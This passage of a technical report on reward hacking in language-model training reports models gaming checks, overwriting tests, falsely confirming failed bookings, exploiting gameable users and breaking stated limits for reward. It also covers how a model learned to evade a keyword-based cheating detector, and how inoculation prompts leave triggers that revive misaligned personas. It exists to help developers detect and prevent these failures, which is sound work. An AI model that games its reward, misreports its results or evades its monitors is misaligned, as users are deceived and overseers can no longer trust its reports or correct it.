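The experiment also shows two ways a test can miss the exploit. GPT-OSS often wrote "let's cheat" before cheating, but Yudelson and Ivanov never saw Kimi announce that it would cheat, so searching Kimi's reasoning for such statements would have found little. On unfamiliar tasks, the models often tried one idea and stopped. In a maze task, they rarely looked for the file containing the reward function, but when they found it, they exploited it. A low rate of cheating on a new task may therefore mean only that the model didn't find the loophole on most attempts.

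### A test procedure

The evaluation should leave the loophole open and run in an isolated environment. If the developer repairs the grader first, a model that tries to overwrite the tests will fail, and the result may look like an honest but weak attempt. The developer should count successful exploits with a check that the model can't alter, such as a hidden set of tests for code or a record of which bookings really exist for the booking assistant.

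*Shortcuts and Boundaries* (Shen, 2026) measured real work separately from reward in this way. On one software task, the reported score neared its maximum while the actual repairs got worse.

Most of the test prompts should come from the same source as the training prompts, with the same system prompt, tools and error messages, but be kept out of training. Dubiński and colleagues point out that someone who doesn't know which training data was bad is unlikely to guess the cue that triggers the bad behavior. A developer who suspects a particular reward has an advantage, because the prompts used with that reward contain the cues the model could have learned.

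The developer can then write matched prompts that differ in one detail. The table gives some pairs for the booking assistant.

| One version | The other version | What a higher rate of lying in the first would suggest |
|---|---|---|
| The user can't see tool errors | The user can see them | The lie depends on the user not knowing |
| Notes describe the user as gullible | Notes describe the user as independent | The model targets certain users |
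| The system prompt from training | A general assistant prompt | The exploit is tied to the training prompt |
| The error message from training | A new message for the same failure | The model learned a narrow cue |

The original model should answer the same pairs, because a change in wording can affect behaviour even without training. If both versions in a pair produce the exploit at the same high rate, that detail isn't the cue, but the exploit is still there.

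Results for each group of users need their own row, with the number of conversations, because an average can hide a group that the model treats badly. The judge's scores also need checking, because Eshuijs and colleagues found that their automated judge rated replies in the two advice environments as less harmful than human readers did. They therefore used it to measure changes and make comparisons, not to estimate absolute levels of harm. A developer should have people read a sample from each group before deciding that a rate is acceptably low.

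Tests should include full tasks as well as chat, because safety training on chat can leave much of the misbehaviour in place on tasks that use tools. A chat benchmark can still show whether the model has forgotten its earlier safety training, but scores can improve while the exploit stays the same, as happened when Williams and colleagues added HH-RLHF data.

Finally, the developer needs a comparison run with the same prompts, safety data and number of steps, but without the loophole. Another run with the loophole and no safety data shows whether the safety data made any difference. Suppose the three runs gave these invented results:

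| Training run | False confirmations after failed bookings | Harmful answers in chat |
|---|---|---|
| Loophole open, no safety data | 80% | 6% |
| Loophole open, safety data added | 78% | 1% |
| Loophole closed, safety data added | 2% | 1% |

The safety data fixed the model's behavior in chat but barely reduced its false confirmations. The last row shows that the model can learn the task without lying, so the loophole is responsible for nearly all the false confirmations. Without that row, the developer might attribute them to fine-tuning in general. Each run needs to be repeated with several random seeds, because whether a model discovers an exploit can depend on chance.

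### How many conversations to sample

Suppose that 2% of a therapy chatbot's users are gameable, as in the experiment by Williams and colleagues, and that the model exploits them in 80% of conversations and never exploits anybody else. The overall rate is then 0.02 × 0.8, or 1.6%. The chance that n random conversations contain no case at all is

(1 − 0.016)ⁿ.

A developer needs about 186 random conversations for a 95% chance of seeing at least one harmful reply. A sample of 100 would contain none about 20% of the time. If the judge recognises only half of the harmful replies, the developer needs 373 conversations.

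One case may not be convincing, because judges make mistakes and ordinary models sometimes give bad advice. Suppose the judge also flags 1% of conversations with a model trained without the loophole, and 1% of the exploitative model's conversations with other users. The overall rates are then 1% for the model trained without the loophole and about 2.6% for the exploitative model. The developer would need about 1,100 conversations with each model to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual 5% significance level.

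Sampling gameable users directly is far more efficient. Two conversations with them give a 96% chance of seeing the exploit, and ten with each model would usually make the difference obvious. A benchmark that contains no such users will show no cases of this exploit, however large it is.

A developer often won't know which users are gameable. To find them, the developer can read the highest-rated conversations from late in training, where a successful exploit should be overrepresented, and look for traits or phrases that the users share. The developer can then use those features to write the matched prompts.

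A random sample with no cases of the exploit gives only an upper limit on its true rate. As a rule of thumb, if n conversations contain no cases, the true rate is below 3/n with 95% confidence. Three thousand clean conversations would put the limit at 0.1%, which allows up to 1,000 cases a day in a service that handles a million conversations a day. The limit holds only if the test users resemble the real ones and the judge can recognise the exploit.

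## What to do when the exploit survives: repair, penalise or reframe

If the exploit still appears in tests, adding more chat data is unlikely to remove it, because the task keeps rewarding it. The developer can repair the task so the exploit stops working, deduct points whenever a reply uses it, or limit what the model learns from the reward. If the exploit has to stay in training, the developer can try to keep the habit from spreading to other situations.

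### Closing the loophole

In *MACO-RL*, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen models with 27 billion parameters on a mix of bug fixing, terminal work, office tasks and building software features from written descriptions. The test environment still contained finished code for some of these features. The model found this code in build folders, installation packages and caches, and copied it.

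In one early run, it did this in 12.33% of its attempts at the feature tasks, but in 42.84% of the attempts that earned a reward and were therefore reinforced. Honest successes were scarce, since a similar model had failed all eight attempts at about 83% of these tasks. As in the earlier arithmetic for hard problems, the exploit takes over most easily where the model can rarely succeed honestly.

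The researchers deleted the leaked copies and the parts of the projects' version history that contained the answers. They also isolated the test files and restored them before scoring, so the model couldn't change its own grade. For the booking assistant, the equivalent repair is to compare each reply with the actual booking records and give a false confirmation no points.

This kind of repair only covers known leaks, and the first try often isn't enough. The office tasks in the same project show how long it can take. A language model helped grade them, and the grading was too lenient about wrongly formatted tool calls. At step 93, one attempt earned full marks even though the software had rejected calls 90 times in 144 turns. Two steps later, every office attempt in the batch contained rejected calls, and the reward collapsed soon afterwards.

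Zhang and colleagues restarted training from step 70 and deducted 0.1 points for each malformed call. The problem returned by step 146. They then restarted from step 130 and cut the limit on turns from 150 to 50, but the reward collapsed again at step 187. Finally, they restarted from step 170, ended any attempt at its first malformed call and gave it a reward of zero. Training then stayed stable through step 270.

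They restarted each time from a version saved before the collapse, which is usually wiser than retraining a model that has already learned the exploit. The developer should also keep a copy of the unrepaired task, since the later tests need the loophole.

### When the score is accurate but the method breaks a rule

Some rewards contain no error to repair. Shen trained Qwen3.5-4B with GRPO on tasks in which breaking a rule let the model do more real work. In one task, the model had to finish computing jobs, partly by sending requests to an outside service. The instructions limited the number of requests, but the service did not enforce the limit, so a model that ignored it could finish more jobs.

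Shen accepted a task only after checking that the model could reach the goal within the rules and that some way of breaking the rules earned more than any way of following them. Shen could therefore count *profitable violations*, in which the model broke a rule and scored higher than it could have by following the rules.

Shen then varied how many of the training tasks contained this conflict. In the other tasks, the limit was high enough for the model to use the service freely. After the same modest amount of training, a model that faced the conflict in 25% of its tasks committed profitable violations in 18.8% of test attempts, compared with 81.3% for a model that faced it in every task.

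The difference didn't last. After 128 updates, the rate for the 25% mix had reached 97.9% (47 of 48 attempts). Runs with about 50% and 100% conflict tasks both ended at 95.8%. On a second task, spending a budget over several periods, the 25% mix reached 83.3%.

The separability argument predicts this result, because diluting the gameable prompts slowed the exploit without changing which behaviour scored best. However, the other 75% of the tasks were not safety data. They rewarded heavy use of the service when the instructions allowed it, so they may have helped the model learn the same actions.

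### How large a penalty has to be

If the developer can detect a violation, the obvious remedy is to deduct points for it. Let V_c be the highest reward that any rule-abiding attempt can earn, and V_s the highest that any violation can earn. The developer subtracts a penalty λ from every violation. The best rule-abiding attempt still earns V_c, while the best violation now earns V_s − λ. Keeping the rules is the better choice when V_c > V_s − λ, which gives Shen's condition:

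λ > V_s − V_c.

The penalty has to exceed the exploit's reward advantage. In the worked example of the booking assistant, a lie earned 1.0 and an honest report 0.6, so any penalty above 0.4 would be enough.

Shen's environments record every action, so the penalty never misses. Most detectors do miss some cases. If a violation is caught with probability q, it loses qλ on average, and the condition becomes

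qλ > V_s − V_c.

If lying has a reward advantage of 0.4 and the penalty λ is 1, the fraction q of lies that the developer catches must exceed 40%. If the detector also flags a fraction f of honest replies, honest replies lose an average of fλ, so (q − f)λ must exceed the advantage. If it flags 10% of honest replies, the developer must catch more than half of the lies.

A penalty on the exploit can make the behaviour rarer than it was before training, which a KL penalty can't do. Suppose the assistant already lies after 10% of failed bookings, and training combines a penalty of 1 for each detected lie with a KL penalty at β = 0.1. Under the best policy, the odds of lying are the original odds times exp((0.4 − q)/0.1), where 0.4 is the extra reward for lying before the penalty and q is the probability that a lie is detected.

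| Lies detected | Factor by which the odds of lying change | Lies after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 54.6 | 86% |
| 20% | 7.4 | 45% |
| 40% | 1 | 10% |
| 60% | 0.14 | 1.5% |
| 100% | 0.0025 | 0.03% |

GRPO limits how far a large penalty can make up for a weak detector, because it rescales the scores within each group of replies. Without this rescaling, a detector paired with a penalty of 10 would need to catch only 4% of the lies. Suppose four replies in a group of eight are lies. If the detector misses all four, GRPO favours them as strongly as it would with no penalty. If it catches one, the rescaling limits how far that reply's score can fall below the others, however large the penalty. Averaged over many such groups, even an enormous penalty discourages lying only if the detector catches about a quarter of the lies.

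The condition must also hold separately for every exploit the model might find. A detector that catches 90% of false confirmations but no evasive replies leaves evasive replies earning as much reward as before. The judge-based filter had this weakness, and it led the booking assistant to talk users out of booking.

#### What the penalty achieved

Shen trained another model from the same starting point, deducting 1 point from any attempt that broke a rule at any stage. The table shows results on the task with limited requests.

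| | Before training | Task reward only | Task reward with penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broke a rule | 27.1% | 75.0% | 8.3% |
| Broke a rule and profited | 12.5% | 70.8% | 0% |
| Reached the goal within the rules | 72.9% | 25.0% | 91.7% |
| Work done under a higher limit (maximum 1) | 0.83 | 1.00 | 0.97 |

The last row matters because a model could avoid the penalty by rarely using the outside service. This one still used it when the instructions allowed, making 9 requests under the strict limit and 17 under the generous one in one pair of tests, without breaking either. Under the higher limit, it did slightly less work than the model trained on the task reward alone.

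Some of this behaviour carried over to tasks the model hadn't trained on. In 32 of these tasks, the model had to publish a finished piece of work, but the owner changed the checking rules and withdrew an approval partway through. A model trained on the task reward alone finished within the rules in 53.1% of attempts, and a model trained with the penalty did so in 89.1%.

That comparison makes the penalty look better than it was, because the untrained model already scored 67.2%. Training on the task reward had made the model worse at following the rules, and the penalty prevented this decline and added about 22 percentage points. When Shen combined the changing rules with limits on an outside supplier, completion within the rules rose only from 45.3% to 56.3%. All the models did the full amount of useful work on both sets, so a test of the finished product would have shown no difference.

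#### Penalising a model that already cheats

The penalty was much less effective on a model that had already learned to break the rules. Shen continued training such a model both with and without the penalty. On the task with limited requests, the version with the penalty broke a rule in 34 of 48 attempts, compared with 44 of 48 for the version without it. On the budget task, the figures were 31 and 43. A model trained with the penalty from the start broke a rule in only 4 of 48 attempts on a similar set of request tasks.

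GRPO probably explains part of the difference. If every attempt in a group breaks a rule, the penalty lowers each score and the group average by the same point, so it has no effect. At a violation rate of 44 in 48, this would happen in about half of all groups of eight, assuming the attempts are independent. A developer who discovers an exploit late should therefore add the penalty and restart from a checkpoint where cheating is rare. If there is no such checkpoint, adding some attempts that follow the rules to each group might help, though Shen didn't test this.

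These results come from a 4-billion-parameter model and tasks with exact records of its actions. Most developers can't check every rule this reliably and will have to depend on a detector that makes mistakes.

### Using a learned monitor as the penalty

Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) built such a detector for coding models in *HACKTRACE*. It reads the model's internal activations while the model writes code, and estimates how likely the code is to contain a shortcut, such as printing the expected answers instead of calculating them. This takes a few milliseconds and needs no second model.

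Jiang and colleagues first decided what to count as cheating, a choice that matters for any detector. Suppose a model deletes a failing test but another test still fails. If the training labels mark only successful exploits, this attempt is labelled honest. On problems where the model could edit the tests, they found that detectors trained on such labels were often worse than chance at telling shortcut attempts from honest work, while detectors trained on labels for all attempts separated the two almost perfectly. A failed attempt earns no reward, but the detector should still flag it, because a slightly better version of the same trick may work next time.

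To test the detector as a penalty, they trained Qwen3-8B with GRPO on programming problems for 120 steps. A solution earned 1 point for passing the visible tests, minus λ times the detector's score (0 to 1). The table shows results on new problems, with ranges where they repeated the experiment under different conditions.

| Penalty weight λ | Passing solutions that cheated | Attempts that passed honestly |
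|---|---|---|
| No penalty | 82–91% | 5–8% |
| 0.5 | 81% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 23% |
| 2 | 2–3% | 29–32% |
| 10 | 1–5% | 27–31% |

The condition for the penalty explains this pattern fairly well. With a strong penalty, the model passed honestly in about 30% of attempts, so honest work earned about 0.3 points on average. A shortcut that the detector recognises with certainty earns 1 − λ. At λ = 0.5 it earns 0.5 points, more than honest work, and the model kept cheating. At λ = 1 it earns zero, so honest work earns more on average, but on a problem the model can't solve, a detected shortcut earns the same as an honest failure. At λ = 2 the shortcut earns −1, which is less than an honest failure.

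The results of longer training also fit this account. At λ = 1, cheating fell to zero between steps 260 and 360, while at λ = 0.5 the penalty never worked well. A developer should therefore compare the penalty with the reward for an honest failure rather than the reward for a perfect solution.

#### When the model learns to avoid the detector

The chance of detection can fall during training, because the model gets more reward for shortcuts that the detector misses. Jiang and colleagues saw this with a simpler detector that checked only which words appeared in the code. They gave its penalty a weight of 10, the largest they used. At first the detector distinguished cheating from honest solutions well, but by step 240 it gave low scores to 339 of 344 shortcuts. The model had mostly stopped writing comments in its cheating code, which removed the words the detector relied on. Cheating rose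 back to 46% of passing solutions.

The detector that read internal activations was not part of that run's reward, and it still flagged 96% of the shortcuts. This suggests that, as a precaution, the developer can train against one detector and keep a different one out of the reward. If their results start to diverge, the model may be learning to evade the first.

The activation-based detector stayed accurate when Jiang and colleagues trained against it, but their longest runs lasted only 360 steps. It also transferred unevenly to other settings. On one unfamiliar set of coding problems, the version they selected as best did only a little better than chance, although an alternative version did well. Their prompts also told the model that shortcuts were acceptable, because Qwen3-8B rarely took them otherwise. The experiment therefore shows how strong a penalty has to be once a model tends to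 cheat, but it doesn't measure how often models cheat in ordinary use.

### Writing new penalties during training

Both penalties require someone to know in advance what the exploit looks like. Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this requirement with a method called Dynalize, described in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*. They worked on counselling and creative writing, where no program can check whether an answer is good, so the reward comes from a model trained on human preferences.

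Every five training steps, a large language model reads 32 recent replies along with their rewards. It looks for undesirable habits that the reward seems to encourage and adds a description of at most one new habit to a list. A smaller model then checks every reply against the current list, and the reply loses 0.5 points for each habit it shows. When a habit no longer appears in the sampled replies, it comes off the list and is no longer penalised.

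Without these penalties, the model's reward kept rising while its replies scored worse on outside benchmarks. The share of counselling replies beginning with "Okay" rose from almost none to about 60%. In creative writing, nearly every story eventually included the word "galactic", whatever the prompt. The next table gives the benchmark scores, with the final score averaged over the last part of the run.

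| | Best score during training | Final score |
|---|---|---|
| Counselling, reward model only | 3.69 | 3.39 |
| Counselling, with evolving penalties | 3.92 | 3.84 |
| Creative writing, reward model only | 58.9 | 56.0 |
| Creative writing, with evolving penalties | 62.1 | 60.8 |

The penalties prevented the decline, and both models also reached a higher peak. Some bad habits remained, but at the end of training counselling replies showed fewer than two of the listed habits on average, compared with more than four without the penalties.

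Baldo and colleagues also tested repairing the reward model instead. They built about 15,000 new preference pairs that favoured replies without the habits the method had found, then retrained the reward model on these and its original 30,000. Its accuracy on test preferences barely changed, and a new model trained on it went through the same rise and decline, mostly with different habits. Correcting a learned reward once may therefore just change which exploit the model learns.

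The method can act only after a habit has appeared in several replies, so users of an early checkpoint might still encounter it. It also works best on habits that a reader can recognise from the text. A false booking confirmation looks like good service unless the reader can see that the tool failed. A developer who uses this method on tasks with tools should give the complete record of each attempt to both the model that writes the penalties and the model that applies them.

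### Using clean data to limit the direction of learning

A small set of honest examples can also restrict how training changes the model. In *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026) compared runs with and without a loophole. The main direction in which the weights changed stayed fairly steady in the honest run but shifted much more in the run that learned the exploit. They tried to prevent that shift with *trusted-direction gradient alignment*.

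They first train the model briefly on clean examples and record how each weight matrix changes. A singular value decomposition breaks this change into separate directions and ranks them by size. They keep the K largest. In the reinforcement learning that follows, each proposed update, or gradient, G is replaced by

G′ = U Λ Uᵀ G.

The columns of U are the K trusted directions, and Λ gives more weight to the larger ones. Multiplying by Uᵀ measures how much of the update lies along each trusted direction, and multiplying by U turns those amounts back into a change in the weights. This removes any part of the update outside the trusted directions. The method therefore limits what the model can learn from the gameable reward, whereas mixing in honest examples gives the model something else to learn alongside the exploit.

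Deng and colleagues tested it on Qwen2.5-3B with maths problems whose prompts contained a loophole. The table shows how well the models did when the loophole was absent, after one and two passes through the training data.

| Training | Best score | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 0.505 | 0.190 | 0.000 |
| One trusted direction | 0.522 | 0.516 | 0.514 |
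| Five trusted directions | 0.530 | 0.518 | 0.529 |
| Ten trusted directions | 0.541 | 0.532 | 0.510 |

The ordinary model learned the loophole within about 50 steps and eventually couldn't solve the problems without it. With one trusted direction, the model had not fully adopted the loophole after 400 steps. With five or ten, it avoided the loophole for about 200 steps. Adding directions lets the model learn more, including the loophole.

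Deng and colleagues call their study preliminary and claim only that the method delays reward hacking. The model is still rewarded for using the loophole, as it was when Zhao and colleagues penalised change under a default prompt. Some of the delay could come from slower learning, since the method discards most of each update. However, the method kept the model's real ability intact, which slower learning alone might not have done for so long.

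The approach seems most promising when the exploit requires a quite different skill from the task, such as copying a leaked answer instead of doing arithmetic. But a polite false confirmation and a polite honest report may depend on much the same directions in the weights, in which case the clean examples would not exclude the lie.

### Telling the model that the exploit is allowed

*Inoculation prompting* leaves the exploit in place but adds an instruction during training that openly permits or requests the unwanted behaviour, which changes what that behaviour means. For the booking assistant, the instruction might say that this is an exercise in which confirming a failed booking is acceptable. The developer removes the instruction before release.

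Inoculation is based on the idea that a model which cheats against its instructions may learn that it is the kind of assistant that deceives people. If the instructions allow the cheating, the same action is consistent with being a helpful assistant, so training is less likely to change the model's behaviour elsewhere. Inoculation is meant to prevent wider misbehaviour and, ideally, to stop the exploit once the instruction is removed. It doesn't discourage the exploit during training and may well encourage it.

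The strongest evidence comes from Anthropic. Dubiński and colleagues report that its researchers found inoculation reduced the misalignment caused by reward hacking by 75% to 90% in a realistic reinforcement learning setup, and that the company has started using it to train Claude. The reduction was in misbehaviour on other tasks, so it doesn't show how often the released model would still use the exploit.

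#### Triggers that the training leaves behind

Dubiński and colleagues tested inoculation in supervised fine-tuning and found that the misbehaviour often remained but appeared only under particular prompts. They trained GPT-4.1 on insecure code with the system prompt "You are a malicious, evil assistant." Without a system prompt, the trained models looked much safer on general questions. But ordinary instructions, such as "You are a maximally truth-seeking AI" or a request to be direct and honest, could bring the misalignment back. The same instructions had no such effect on the original model or on one trained on secure code.

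In the clearest example, the training data had 90 answers that matched Adolf Hitler's biography among 3,000 harmless examples. A model trained on this data without inoculation gave Hitler's name 31% of the time when asked its own name in the format used for those answers. The researchers then trained ten models with the instruction "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Seven of them gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of replies when there was no system prompt.

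When the researchers used the training instruction itself, the rate rose to nearly 100%, far above the rate without inoculation. "When roleplaying, be funny!" brought the persona back in up to 90% of one model's replies, but never in some other models. Even the opposite instruction, "Never adopt any unexpected characters", could bring it back. A second inoculation prompt worked much better and failed only under instructions very close to it. The exact wording therefore matters, and it's hard to predict which wording will be safe.

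Training that resembles reinforcement learning may leave fewer triggers. After GPT-4.1 was trained on its own false answers to trivia questions, with an instruction that requested them, only that exact instruction still caused misalignment. Training DeepSeek-V3.1 on another model's reasoning as well as its answers cut misalignment under the original instruction to 3.1%, from 18.4% in a comparable run without reasoning. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that reasoning such as "the user wants an incorrect answer" explains the behaviour much as the inoculation prompt does. These differences may explain Anthropic's better results, as may its testing without the training instruction.

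#### Separating inoculation from a change of prompt

A behaviour may seem to disappear after training only because the test prompt differs from the training prompt. *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results* (2026) tested this with prompts unrelated to the behaviour, such as a statement that Venus is the only planet that spins clockwise. In some experiments, training with an irrelevant prompt and then removing it also suppressed what the model had learned. In others it had no effect, and in one it made the learned behaviour spread more.

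The same study replaced the inoculation prompt with thousands of rephrased versions, so that the model couldn't rely on one wording. This often restored useful behaviour that the fixed prompt had suppressed, but it usually brought back some of the unwanted behaviour too. In an experiment with models trained to game stated scoring criteria, rephrasing removed most of inoculation's benefit. At least part of the apparent protection therefore comes from the model linking everything it learned to a prompt that is later removed, and that part seems to vary widely in size between experiments.

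A developer who tries inoculation should train a second model with an irrelevant prompt of similar length. If both models look equally safe, the permission to cheat didn't produce the benefit. The matched-prompt tests should include the original instruction, paraphrases of it, its opposite, and the system prompts that customers are likely to write. Relying on inoculation alone would be unwise for the booking assistant, because a business might easily write an instruction that resembles the one used in training.

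### Choosing a remedy

A developer can combine these remedies, and might close the known leaks, penalise the violations that a program can check, and use a monitor for the rest. Inoculation makes most sense as an extra precaution against exploits that might still get through.

| Remedy | What it needs | Best evidence | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repair the task | Somebody who has found the loophole and can close it | Office-task training stayed stable for 100 steps after the third repair | Other loopholes stay open |
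| Penalise recorded violations | An exact record of what the model did, and a penalty larger than the exploit's advantage | Profitable violations fell to 0%, compared with 70.8% without the penalty | It repairs models that already cheat only partly |
| Penalise with a learned monitor | Labelled examples of attempted cheating, and a strong penalty | Cheating fell to 1–5% of passing solutions, from 82–91% | A weak penalty does little, and the model may learn to avoid detection |
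| Write penalties during training | A capable model to read the replies and another to check them | Benchmark scores rose in counselling and creative writing | It reacts only to habits that have already appeared and that a reader can recognise |
| Limit the direction of updates | Clean examples of the task | Real maths ability survived two passes through the data instead of falling to zero | The exploit may arrive later, or lie in the trusted directions |
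| Inoculation prompting | An instruction that describes the exploit | Misalignment on other tasks fell by 75–90% in Anthropic's training | The exploit keeps its reward, and similar prompts can trigger the bad behaviour |
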